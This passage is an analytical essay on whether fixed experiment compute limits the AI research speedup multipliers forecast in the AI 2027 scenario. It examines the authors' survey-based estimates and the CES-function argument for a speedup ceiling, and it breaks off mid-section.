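# Can experiment compute cap the research speedups forecast in AI 2027?

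## What AI 2027 forecasts and what it holds fixed

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop through the end of 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to do AI research, so that each generation helps build the next. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that matches the best human programmers and works much faster. By December it has one that far outperforms people at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

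AI developers can make better systems by using more computing power (compute) or by improving the methods and data that turn compute into capability. The second is called algorithmic progress, or software progress. It can compound quickly because a company can apply a better training method almost at once, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in quantity. If AI systems improved the software, and the better software made them better researchers, progress might accelerate on existing hardware. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

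The numbers for this part of the scenario come from a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It estimates how long it would take to get from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence with no increase in training compute. The median estimate is about one year, with very wide margins of error.

### The milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland start their forecast in March 2027, with the arrival of the superhuman coder. By their definition, a company with this system could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. These tasks include writing and running experiments but not deciding which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher has the same speed and numbers but does the best researcher's whole job, including choosing experiments.

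On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best human researcher as the best human researcher is above the company's median researcher. So if the best researcher's labor is worth three times the median's, this system's labor is worth nine times the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence has roughly this kind of superiority in every cognitive task.

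| Milestone | Median date (80% interval) | AI R&D progress multiplier | Median time to the next milestone with human researchers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
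| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | – |

The dates come from the last two columns. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long people working alone would need to get from one milestone to the next. They then run a simulation in which AI speeds up that work by a multiplier that rises from each milestone's value to the next. In the simulation, the 19 years of human research between the second and third milestones take about four months. The multipliers are based on small surveys and the authors' judgement, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

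Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since revised parts of the AI 2027 forecast. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the real pace of AI progress at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began. Their newer model accounts for the time it takes to retrain systems with new methods and gives a somewhat slower takeoff.

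### What the multiplier measures

The AI R&D progress multiplier measures how much faster a company makes algorithmic progress when its researchers use AI than the same company would without it. If the company would need N weeks without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI, the multiplier is N. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026, so it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI assistants as it would in a week and a half without them.

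Kokotajlo and Lifland define the comparison in an appendix. Neither version of the company may do significant compute scaling. They suggest allowing perhaps 1%, only for trying out improved algorithms. The version without AI may still use AI systems as the subjects of experiments or to generate training data, but not to come up with ideas, set priorities or write the code. Its human workforce is the one that past hiring trends would have produced. Without this last condition, a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing its researchers, with no change in its AI.

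The multiplier also accounts for everything that takes time, including waiting for experiments to finish. The figures of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 therefore already reflect whatever delay AI 2027 expects from scarce compute. A critic who thinks slow experiments make these figures too high has to argue that AI 2027 underestimates that delay.

### Where the compute goes

An AI company's chips do several jobs, and three of them matter for this dispute. The main training run produces the next flagship model. Experiments test research ideas, usually at a much smaller scale. And once AI systems do research, the company needs chips to run those systems as workers. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected how the leading company would divide its compute:

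| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI research workers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean calls these shares a best guess, and the reasoning behind them is more useful than the exact values. AI workers need so little compute that a 6% share is enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies. Dean does not raise that share because the company would then have plenty of research labor but too few chips for experiments. As AI takes over the labor, experiment compute becomes "an increasingly important bottleneck to progress", so its share grows almost ninefold.

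Dean forecasts that the company's total compute will also grow, from an average of 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) to 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. Multiplying the total by the share used for experiments gives about 1 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 and more than 5 million by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead hold compute for training and experiments at its level when the company trained the superhuman coder, and they list this as a limitation of their forecast. The dates and multipliers in the supplement are therefore supposed to hold without the growth in experiment compute that the scenario describes.

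### One research cycle

In a research project, people repeat a cycle of coming up with an idea, deciding whether it is worth testing, writing the code, running the experiment on the chips, and studying the result to decide what to try next. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, the main training run uses most of the compute, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that pass these tests go on to larger ones, and the best are used in the main training run.

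Faster workers shorten the thinking and the coding, but they don't make the chips compute faster. Suppose a hypothetical project spends two days writing code, four days running the experiment, and one day on analysis and planning. If the coding were 30 times faster, the cycle would drop from seven days to about five, a speedup of 1.4. If the analysis and planning were also 30 times faster, the cycle would still take a little over four days, a speedup of 1.7.

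For the company as a whole even this may be too generous. While one team writes code, the chips are usually busy with another team's experiment, so finishing the code sooner does not create more chip time. The gain has to come from getting more out of each hour of it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland list several ways in which abundant coding labor could help:

- The company can concentrate its chips on the most promising project, since that project's next experiment is always ready to go.
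- AI workers can check an experiment for bugs before it starts and stop it once the answer is clear.
- Teams can redesign experiments to be smaller, or move toward research that needs little compute.

AI 2027 includes a guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding step about 100 times faster, and it forecasts a 5 times speedup for algorithmic progress as a whole.

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole, however fast the other parts become. Kokotajlo and Lifland grant that there is "some truth" in applying the law to AI research, but they reject it as a ceiling because it assumes that the same steps must happen the same number of times. Their counterexample is an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying them out took half of the researchers' time at the start, such an AI could more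 than double the pace of research, because the company would learn more from each experiment.

The skill in that example is research taste. Researchers with good taste pick experiments that teach them more, and they draw the right conclusions from the results. One can write the pace of research as a product:

progress per month = experiments per month × progress per experiment

Fixed compute limits how many experiments of a given size can be run, but better taste makes each one more valuable. If an AI picks experiments that are ten times as valuable, progress goes ten times faster on the same chips, regardless of the rest of the cycle. Much of the forecast depends on this improvement in taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" if experiment selection does not improve, and the step from 25 to 250 comes entirely from better researchers,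 with no change in their speed or number.

### What the scenario says about the bottleneck

The scenario in *AI 2027* includes the same discounts. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a workforce equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times. By the definition of a superhuman coder, that is about 900 times the labor of a research staff made up entirely of top coders. Algorithmic progress is only 4 times faster, which *AI 2027* attributes to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labor. By June, the company uses 6% of its compute to run AI workers and 25% for experiments, and algorithmic progress is 10 times faster. Human researchers still contribute some research taste, and without them research would slow by half.

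AI 2027 states the compute limit most plainly in its September entry. By then, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any human, at about 50 times human thinking speed. AI 2027 puts the research multiplier at about 50 and says it is no higher because the company is "heavily bottlenecked on compute to run experiments". The forecast therefore already accounts for the bottleneck, and still estimates that OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress in a week.

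### Speed, acceleration and overall progress

A multiplier describes the pace of research at one moment, relative to what humans would manage, and a high value does not guarantee that the pace will last. In an example from *AI 2027*, the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year, and AI then raises the multiplier to 100, so the cost halves every 3.65 days. If only five to ten halvings remain before research hits hard limits, it will reach them within about five weeks.

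Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on a different quantity, the returns to research (r), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose that research input grows in step with software efficiency, because better software means more and better AI researchers on the same chips. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the one before. If r is 2, each doubling of research input takes half as long as the last and doubles efficiency twice, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply r to the value of the AI's labor instead of to efficiency, and expect r to fall as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. Compute also matters because experiments are part of the research input, and with fixed hardware that part does not automatically grow along with the labor.

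The multiplier also applies only to algorithmic progress. *AI 2027* attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, overall AI progress speeds up by roughly half the multiplier, so the 4x forecast for March 2027 becomes about 2x overall, and the 10x for June becomes about 5x. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 assessment by the AI safety group Redwood Research, likewise estimates that AI currently speeds up engineering work by 1.6x but overall AI progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x. Engineering is only part of research labor, and labor is only one input to algorithmic progress, alongside compute for experiments.

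### The dispute

Skeptics say that researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so clever AI cannot get around a shortage of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario for a general audience, calls this "directionally correct" but thinks that intelligence can still add speed in many small ways, and that the gains compound. Both sides accept that scarce compute holds research back, but they disagree about how large the multiplier can become while compute stays fixed. The critics argue that it has a ceiling no amount of labor can raise. If the multiplier stuck at 10, the 19 years of human research between the second and third milestones would take almost two years instead of four months, and the 95 years after that would take nine and a half years instead of two months.

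## How the authors arrived at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000

When Kokotajlo and Lifland published their forecast in April 2025, no company had automated its AI research, so they could not measure the multipliers directly. They reached 5 by listing the ways fast, cheap coding could help and guessing how much each would help. They reached 25 mainly from polls and interviews in which researchers imagined having less compute or far more help. They reached 250 and 2,000 by extrapolating beyond the human range from a survey result about how far the best researchers outperform typical ones.

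### The superhuman coder: 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of a superhuman coder by multiplying five ranges:

| Effect | Speedup | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the best project | 1.5 to 3 | The next experiment is always ready, so one team can keep all the chips busy |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | Teams redesign experiments to use less compute, or choose research that needs little |
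| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | AI workers catch bugs in advance, stop experiments early and use the chips more fully |
| Richer experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | Each run tests more variables or rules out more alternative explanations |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | Copies of the same AI share the same blind spots |

The largest gain comes from how companies divide their chips. Suppose a company gives its best team 20% of its compute. Giving that team all of it would provide five times as much compute but make the team only about 1.5 times faster, because the team would still spend much of its time writing code while the chips sat idle or did less important work. That is too small a gain to justify stopping everyone else's research. With a superhuman coder, the team could launch each experiment soon after the last one finished and go about five times faster. The company could then move its chips to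 whichever project mattered most. Other teams would have to wait, and the authors estimate that the whole company would speed up by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

The other gains are smaller. Some research loses most of its value when teams shrink the experiments, but other research needs little compute, such as building scaffolding, the software that helps a model carry out long tasks. Even leading companies waste compute, often running medium-sized experiments overnight with no one watching.

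The geometric midpoints of the five ranges multiply to 5.8. The authors' simulation gave the same result, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. The product would be 1.9 if every effect were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every effect were at the top. The authors considered adjusting the estimate upward, because a superhuman coder could also build better training environments and help a little with choosing experiments, and downward, because the time people spend thinking and planning might hold research back sooner than expected. They settled on 5 and called it "just a guess".

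These estimates already allow for scarce compute, but none of the five ranges comes from a measurement or a survey. Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, calls this part of the forecast "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities".

### The superhuman AI researcher: 25

A superhuman AI researcher also chooses the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect in three ways and got 417, 26 and 24.

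**Listing the gains.** They got 417 by extending the list they had used for the coder. On top of the coder's own multiplier, they added:

- 1.5 to 3 for more flexible use of compute
- 1.5 to 3 for debugging experiment designs and stopping experiments early
- 1.5 to 3 for making experiments smaller still
- 1.1 to 1.5 for richer experiments
- 2 to 8 for better research taste from the sheer quantity of thinking
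- 1.5 to 5 for better research taste from the quality of that thinking
- 0.3 to 1 for the blind spots of a uniform workforce

The 90% interval ran from 130 to 1,900. The authors set this result aside because it "feels too high".

That decision also casts doubt on the 5, since they got it the same way. Each guess on such a list may look reasonable by itself, but if all of them are a little generous, the errors multiply. The authors acknowledge the problem and count it as a reason to lower the coder's multiplier, though they only lowered it from 5.8 to 5.

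**Polls about having less compute.** The calculation that gave 26 starts with a company where everyone works 30 times faster and the chips stay the same. In what feels like a month to these workers, the chips do one day of computing. To them, the company has lost 29/30 of its compute. Today's researchers can estimate how much their own work would slow down with less compute, though they can't say much about life in an automated company. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue similarly that if a lab with fewer researchers and less time would make much less progress on the same total compute, a lab with a huge number of automated researchers should make much more.

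Kokotajlo and Lifland had two informal polls to work with. In a Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. About 26% said less than 1.2 times as fast, 37% said more than twice as fast, and the rest gave answers in between. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer to the same question was 1.18 times as fast.

Respondents to the Slack poll also estimated how fast research would go with a tenth of the compute, which is the figure the calculation needs. The median answer was 60% of normal speed, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. The person who answered 100% meant theoretical research only and gave 50% for empirical research, which the authors counted as a separate answer. Safety researchers probably depend less on compute than people who build frontier models, so the authors lowered the 60% to 40%, guessing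 at the size of the adjustment.

They then had to get from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth. They assumed that each tenfold cut reduces speed to 40% of what it was. A thirtyfold cut equals about 1.48 tenfold cuts (log 30 / log 10), so the formula is:

0.4^1.48 ≈ 0.26

The authors wrote down this formula but gave the answer as 0.22. That figure implies that workers who are 30 times faster make progress 30 × 0.22 ≈ 7 times faster, when the correct result is about 7.75 times. The error is small and made the forecast slightly more cautious.

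Next, they turned this imaginary company into the one in their forecast.

- **More workers (× 3).** The company also has 30 times as many researchers. They can put more thought into designing each experiment, watch it as it runs, and pursue work that needs no costly experiments, such as theory. The authors' 90% interval is 1.5 to 6.
- **Better workers (× 2.5).** Between November 2024 and March 2025, the authors asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, compared with everyone being at the median. The authors themselves had guessed 4 times, and the median answer was 6.25. Real companies already have a mix of people, so the authors counted half of this gap on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of 6.25.
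- **Sameness (× about 0.5).** Copies of one AI lack the variety of a human staff. The authors "wildly guess" that this multiplies the pace by somewhere between 0.28 and 0.95.

The result is 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. It depends heavily on the adjusted answer from the Slack poll:

| Assumed speed with a tenth of the compute | Speedup from working 30 times faster | Final multiplier |
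|---|---|---|
| 20% (lowest answer in the Slack poll) | 2.8 | 10 |
| 40% (authors' figure, as published) | 7 | 26 |
| 40% (with the arithmetic corrected) | 7.75 | 29 |
| 60% (median answer in the Slack poll) | 14 | 52 |

The formula also assumes that compute never becomes a hard limit. If every tenfold cut in compute has the same proportional effect, doubling the workers' speed always makes research about 1.5 times faster, however fast they already are. The critics of AI 2027 expect each further cut to slow research by a larger factor than the last.

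The Slack poll is weak evidence that they are right. Respondents expected to slow to 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. If the effect were constant, they would go 1.67 times faster with ten times as much, but they expected to go only 1.18 times faster. Their answers therefore suggest that compute matters more as it gets scarcer. Six people's guesses can't establish the shape of the curve, but if the curve does keep getting steeper as compute falls, the authors' extrapolation from a tenth to a thirtieth makes the multiplier too high.

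The estimate of 24 comes from interviews that Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson report in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research nonprofit Forethought. In March 2024, five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered a scenario in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times faster than a human. In this scenario, compute for training and experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the company got extra compute to run the copies.

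The researchers estimated how long the company would take to make several years' worth of normal AI progress. They also estimated how much particular improvements would speed up experiments or whole projects:

| Researcher | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better experiment design | Smaller experiments | Better use of chips and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x to 3x | 1.3x | 1.15x | 1.05x | 1.2x |
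| 2 | 3.3x | 1.5x to 2x | Less than no bugs | More than no bugs | Similar to no bugs |
| 3 | 20x | 2x to 5x | 2x to 4x | 10x | 10x to 100x |
| 4 | 10x at first, then about 3x | 2x to 5x | 2x to 5x | "Massively" faster | Little effect |
| 5 | 3x to 10x | 1.05x | 1.1x to 1.15x | 1.15x to 1.2x | 1.05x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland took about 5 as the average for overall progress. They doubled it to convert overall progress into algorithmic progress. They then multiplied by 2.5 because the interviewees had imagined copies of ordinary employees, whereas a superhuman AI researcher matches the best employee. This gave 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112.

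The authors trusted the polls and the interviews more than the list of gains, and they were surprised that the two results were so close. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both calculations use the same 2.5, from the same eight people. They also treat two other factors differently:

- The calculation from the polls includes a discount for sameness, and the one from the interviews does not, although it also replaces a varied staff with copies of the best researcher. The same discount would lower 24 to about 12.
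- The interviewees took into account that AI workers don't sleep, and the calculation from the polls leaves this out. Lifland would have raised the 7 to about 10 for this reason, while Kokotajlo preferred to keep it. Lifland's figure would raise 26 to about 37.

With both changes, the estimates would be 12 and 37. A forecast of 25 still falls between them, but the evidence supports that range better than a single number.

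### What the interviewees said about experiments

Most researchers Forethought interviewed named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on progress. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so more labor would not bring an enormous speedup. Another could think of many things to improve, from model architecture to training data selection, but testing these ideas would still take compute.

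They expected larger gains from small experiments than from big ones. At small scales, writing the code often takes longer than running it, so a company that could code instantly could test many more ideas. But small-scale results don't always carry over to larger models. One researcher pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, may not improve a model as small as GPT-2 even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that relied only on small tests could miss ideas like this.

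The interviewees disagreed most about the gain from better use of chips and staff, with answers from 1.05x to 100x. Concentrating compute on the best project is the largest gain in the superhuman coder estimate, so this disagreement affects it. At least one interviewee thought companies already optimize their use of chips heavily, especially for large experiments. If concentrating compute gained only 10%, the coder's multiplier would drop from 5.8 to about 3.

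Kokotajlo and Lifland noticed that the interviewees' answers for particular improvements usually multiply to more than their direct answers for overall progress. The products averaged 14, compared with 5 for the direct answers. Researcher 3 accounts for much of the gap, because even the low ends of this person's ranges multiply to 400, while the direct answer was 20. Researcher 5's answers multiply to about 1.5 at most, which is less than the direct answer of at least 3. The interviewees were guessing, and many stressed how uncertain they were.

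Leibowich and his colleagues found all five interviewees through their own professional networks and think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The interviewees imagined a growing supply of compute, so their answers don't exactly fit a multiplier that holds compute fixed.

### Beyond the best researchers: 250 and 2,000

Kokotajlo and Lifland had nobody to survey about research taste above the human range, so they assumed that the differences between human researchers continue upward at the same rate.

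In their survey of eight current and former lab employees, the gap between a company of median researchers and a company of top researchers was 6.25 times for all skills together and 3.25 times for research taste alone. They used 3.25, because once AI does all the engineering, better engineering may add little. By definition, the superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human:

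3.25 × 3.25 ≈ 10, and 25 × 10 = 250

A small change in the survey result changes the multiplier a lot, because the calculation squares that result. The multiplier would be 100 if the gap in taste were 2, and almost 1,000 if the authors had used 6.25.

The authors estimated that the step to artificial superintelligence is 1.25 times as large as the step from 25 to 250. Most of it is the gap between being far better than the best researcher at one company and being far better than the best in the whole field. The rest, about half the size of the previous step, is for learning to do every other cognitive task equally well. A step of this size would multiply the speedup by 10^1.25, or about 18, raising it from 250 to roughly 4,400. The authors expected diminishing returns, so they reduced the 18 to 8, which gives 2,000. They don't explain why they chose 8. They also counted the half step for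 other cognitive tasks as if it sped up AI research. Leaving out both that half step and the reduction to 8 would give about 1,400.

The authors extrapolate this far because they see no sign of a limit, or of sharply diminishing returns, at the top of the human range. A few researchers are much better than even their highly selected peers. The authors guess that if there were a thousand or a million times as many people, someone would have about ten times the research taste of today's best, and could make the same progress with a tenth of the experimental resources. AI systems could also have designs that evolution never tried. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that better taste alone could eventually make research at least 1,000 times faster than the best humans can make it, though they call part of this reasoning "highly speculative".

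In Forethought's interviews, one researcher disagreed because they thought many people are already very good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can improve. Another thought that a small share of experiments provides most of the value, in which case choosing better could help a lot. The steps to 250 and 2,000 depend on which of them is right.

### The years of human research

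The forecast's dates also depend on how long humans alone would need for each step. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said these estimates were rougher than the multipliers and probably the biggest weakness of the method.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years between the second and third milestones from a guess about an earlier step. They assumed that the company would have built up 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time it could automate its median researcher. They guessed that humans would need another 5 years to reach an AI as good as the best researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5, from 10 to 15. The next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the total has to be multiplied by 1.5², or 2.25. That brings it to about 34, 19 years more than before. If the first step took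 10 years instead of 5, the second would take 60.

These figures also imply that r, the returns to research, is about 4. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which presents the authors' later model, describes this value as "crudely estimated".

### How much of the forecast rests on judgement

The surveys give the forecast less support than the number of respondents suggests. The formulas don't use the 185 answers to the Twitter poll, because the question was about having more compute. They use answers from at most 19 people: six in the Slack poll, eight in the survey about researcher quality, and five in the interviews. The authors chose the adjustments that connect these answers, including the drop from 60% to 40%, the 3 for extra workers and the discount for sameness.

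The authors also discount the multipliers for scarce compute by very different amounts. The discount is largest for the superhuman AI researcher. At that stage the company has 900 times as much labor, but the authors expect progress to be only 7 × 3 = 21 times faster before they adjust for the workers' quality and sameness.

The authors apply no separate discount for compute between 25 and 2,000. Each improvement in research taste speeds up progress by the full amount, except for a reduction for diminishing returns in the last step. This follows from Kokotajlo and Lifland's view that better taste multiplies the value of each experiment. But the figure of 3.25 comes from eight people who were comparing human staffs working at human speed, and the authors apply it to a company with hundreds of times more labor per chip.

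With compute fixed, a multiplier of 2,000 means that each hour of chip time yields about 2,000 times as much algorithmic progress as human researchers would get from it. The company would make a year of human progress in less than four and a half hours. Medium-sized experiments at today's companies often run overnight, so researchers would have to make more than a year's worth of progress before they could learn from the final result of one such experiment.

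## The case that fixed compute caps the speedup

People at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, have made the best-known argument that fixed compute rules out multipliers as high as 2,000. Machine learning researchers can rarely work out on paper whether an idea will improve a model, so they have to test it, and tests need compute. If labor and compute are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other, a company that adds only labor gains less and less. The easy improvements also run out, so each further gain takes more research than the last. Progress on fixed hardware would then speed up for a while, reach a limit, and slow down.

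Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made this case in early 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They granted that if research needed only researchers' effort, a software intelligence explosion might be about as likely as not. But they thought research also needs data from experiments, so any acceleration would end once the company ran short of compute and needed more chips. AI could speed up the supply of chips too, but only after spreading through the chip industry and probably much of the wider economy.

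Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, added two reasons for doubt. A researcher's job is messier than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it may be no easier than automating remote work in general. Also, most of the important software innovations seem to work only at large scale, so software progress may slow if training runs stop growing. Erdil called these arguments "not very strong". He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would be ten times faster for at least a few months while compute no more than doubled.

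These doubts are partly about whether AI could automate research so soon. In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked on his podcast how likely a software intelligence explosion would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027. Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked with Erdil at Epoch AI, said the chance was "quite high", because reaching that level with so little compute would require a lot of software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast starts from a similar scenario.

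### The evidence that research needs both

Compute for AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. Epoch AI notes that AI has had the fastest growth in both among the kinds of software it has studied. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu said that traditional software has improved by about 30% a year, roughly in line with hardware, and that AI progress sped up when companies began scaling up compute for deep learning. He also said that most new algorithms come from labs with many chips, and that several of the biggest innovations were ways to use hardware better. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets chips do more work in parallel, and FlashAttention makes one of the transformer's main steps more efficient.

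Patel replied that two things can grow together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil answered that either input can be the bottleneck, so a well-run company can beat one that has more compute but wastes it. His answer is fair, but it means that comparing companies can't settle much, because the theory would fit whichever company won.

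The growth rates have a similar weakness. They cover a period in which compute kept growing, so they don't measure what happens when labor grows and compute does not. Besiroglu said that measuring this would require increasing one input much more than the other, which companies rarely try because it is inefficient. Some AI companies give different teams different amounts of staff and compute, but he knew of no published results.

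Epoch AI also cites earlier automation as evidence. Software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have each taken over part of researchers' work, but science did not speed up dramatically. Erdil and Barnett concede that this is weak evidence about labor and experiments in particular. If people still do half of a project's tasks, they can hold it back even when chips are plentiful.

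Kokotajlo and Lifland responded to the general view that compute drives AI progress with several reasons for expecting faster progress than the critics do:

- Their survey put the gap between median and top researchers at about six times, on the same compute.
- AI companies pay their best researchers very high salaries.
- Models have kept getting better at a fixed compute cost.
- AI workers can cooperate in ways that people cannot.
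- AI will probably still be far from the limits of intelligence when it automates research.

Most of these points are compatible with the critics' view. If good researchers are scarce and compute is growing quickly, complementarity implies that each good researcher is very valuable, but not that the millionth would be. The models that improved at a fixed cost came from companies whose experiment compute was growing. The survey result is more relevant because it holds compute fixed, but it is about better researchers rather than more of them.

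### The speedup ceiling

Tom Davidson put the critics' argument into a formula in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), before arguing that compute is probably less of a bottleneck than the formula suggests. He used the CES function, which economists use to relate output to two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- **Y** is the pace of software progress. Today's pace is 1.
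- **K** is the amount of compute, and today's amount is 1.
- **L** is the amount of cognitive labor, and today's amount is 1.
- **α** is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Starting from today's mix, 1% more compute raises the pace by α%, and 1% more labor raises it by (1 − α)%.
- **ρ** describes how easily one input replaces the other. It equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution.

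CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative.

To find the ceiling, keep K at 1 and let L grow. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, so the labor term disappears and only the compute term is left:

Y → α^(1/ρ)

This is the fastest possible pace with unlimited labor and today's compute. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

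Epoch AI used a value of 0.7 for σ, from a study of American manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.43. If labor and compute have equal weight, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.33), or about 5. Most of the speedup comes early:

| Labor compared with today | Pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 |
| 30 times | 3.1 |
| 900 times | 4.5 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.0 |

The superhuman AI researcher in AI 2027 provides 900 times as much labor, even before counting its greater skill. Under these assumptions, that much labor would make progress 4.5 times faster, while AI 2027 forecasts 25 times faster. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the maximum speedup drops to 2.6 times.

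The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights, raising σ from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the ceiling from 5 to 512. This table shows the lowest σ at which the ceiling is as high as each of AI 2027's multipliers:

| Multiplier | σ with equal weights | σ with a compute weight of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 250 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

If labor is limited, σ would have to be somewhat higher still. So even if labor and compute are complements, as the critics say, AI 2027's multipliers could still be possible if σ is close enough to 1.

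Amdahl's law is a special case of the same formula, with σ at 0.5. If experiments take half of a project's time and never get faster, the project can at most double its speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that researchers don't have to repeat the same steps, which is a good reason to think σ is above 0.5. But even with σ at 0.7, which lets researchers replace some experiments with more thought, the speedup can't exceed a factor of 5.

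Companies also have to collect data from people, which might stay slow. In the same reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland say they expect AI-generated data to ease that shortage. Even if it does, the company still needs chips for its experiments.

### Where the 0.7 comes from

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they borrowed one from *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, a 2014 working paper by Oberfield and Raval that estimated how easily American manufacturers substitute between labor and capital, such as machines. A σ of 0.7 means that if wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of capital, manufacturers use about 7% more capital per worker.

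The journal version, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021), lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 0.7. Oberfield and Raval used census data to compare individual factories in high-wage and low-wage areas. Within a single factory, σ was about 0.3 to 0.5. It is higher for the whole sector because factories that rely more on machines gain business when wages rise. At 0.5, the ceiling with equal weights is 2, so Epoch AI's figure is at the generous end of this range.

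But other evidence in the journal version suggests a higher ceiling. Oberfield and Raval found that when manufacturers can also develop new technology in response to prices, σ lies somewhere between their main estimate and 1. AI researchers could likewise invent ways of doing research that need fewer experiments. Oberfield and Raval also list other economists' estimates of σ for manufacturing and for whole economies, which range from 0.5 to 1.6. Two of the estimates for American manufacturing, 0.78 and 0.80, would give ceilings of 12 and 16, and the estimates above 1 would give no ceiling.

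The evidence from the wider economy does not establish a ceiling of 5, and an AI company may not resemble a factory. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of a CES function to data from four AI companies and got conflicting results. Erdil and Barnett described their own evidence as low quality and said that σ for AI research could be 1 or higher.

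### How much weight compute gets

The ceiling of 5 also depends on giving labor and compute equal weight, which Davidson did for simplicity. One way to check this is to ask what the formula predicts for a company that loses most of its compute. With equal weights and a σ of 0.7, a company with a tenth of its compute would work at 24% of its current speed. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's Slack poll, the lowest answer was 20% and the median was 60%, which they adjusted to 40%. Choosing α to match these answers gives very different ceilings:

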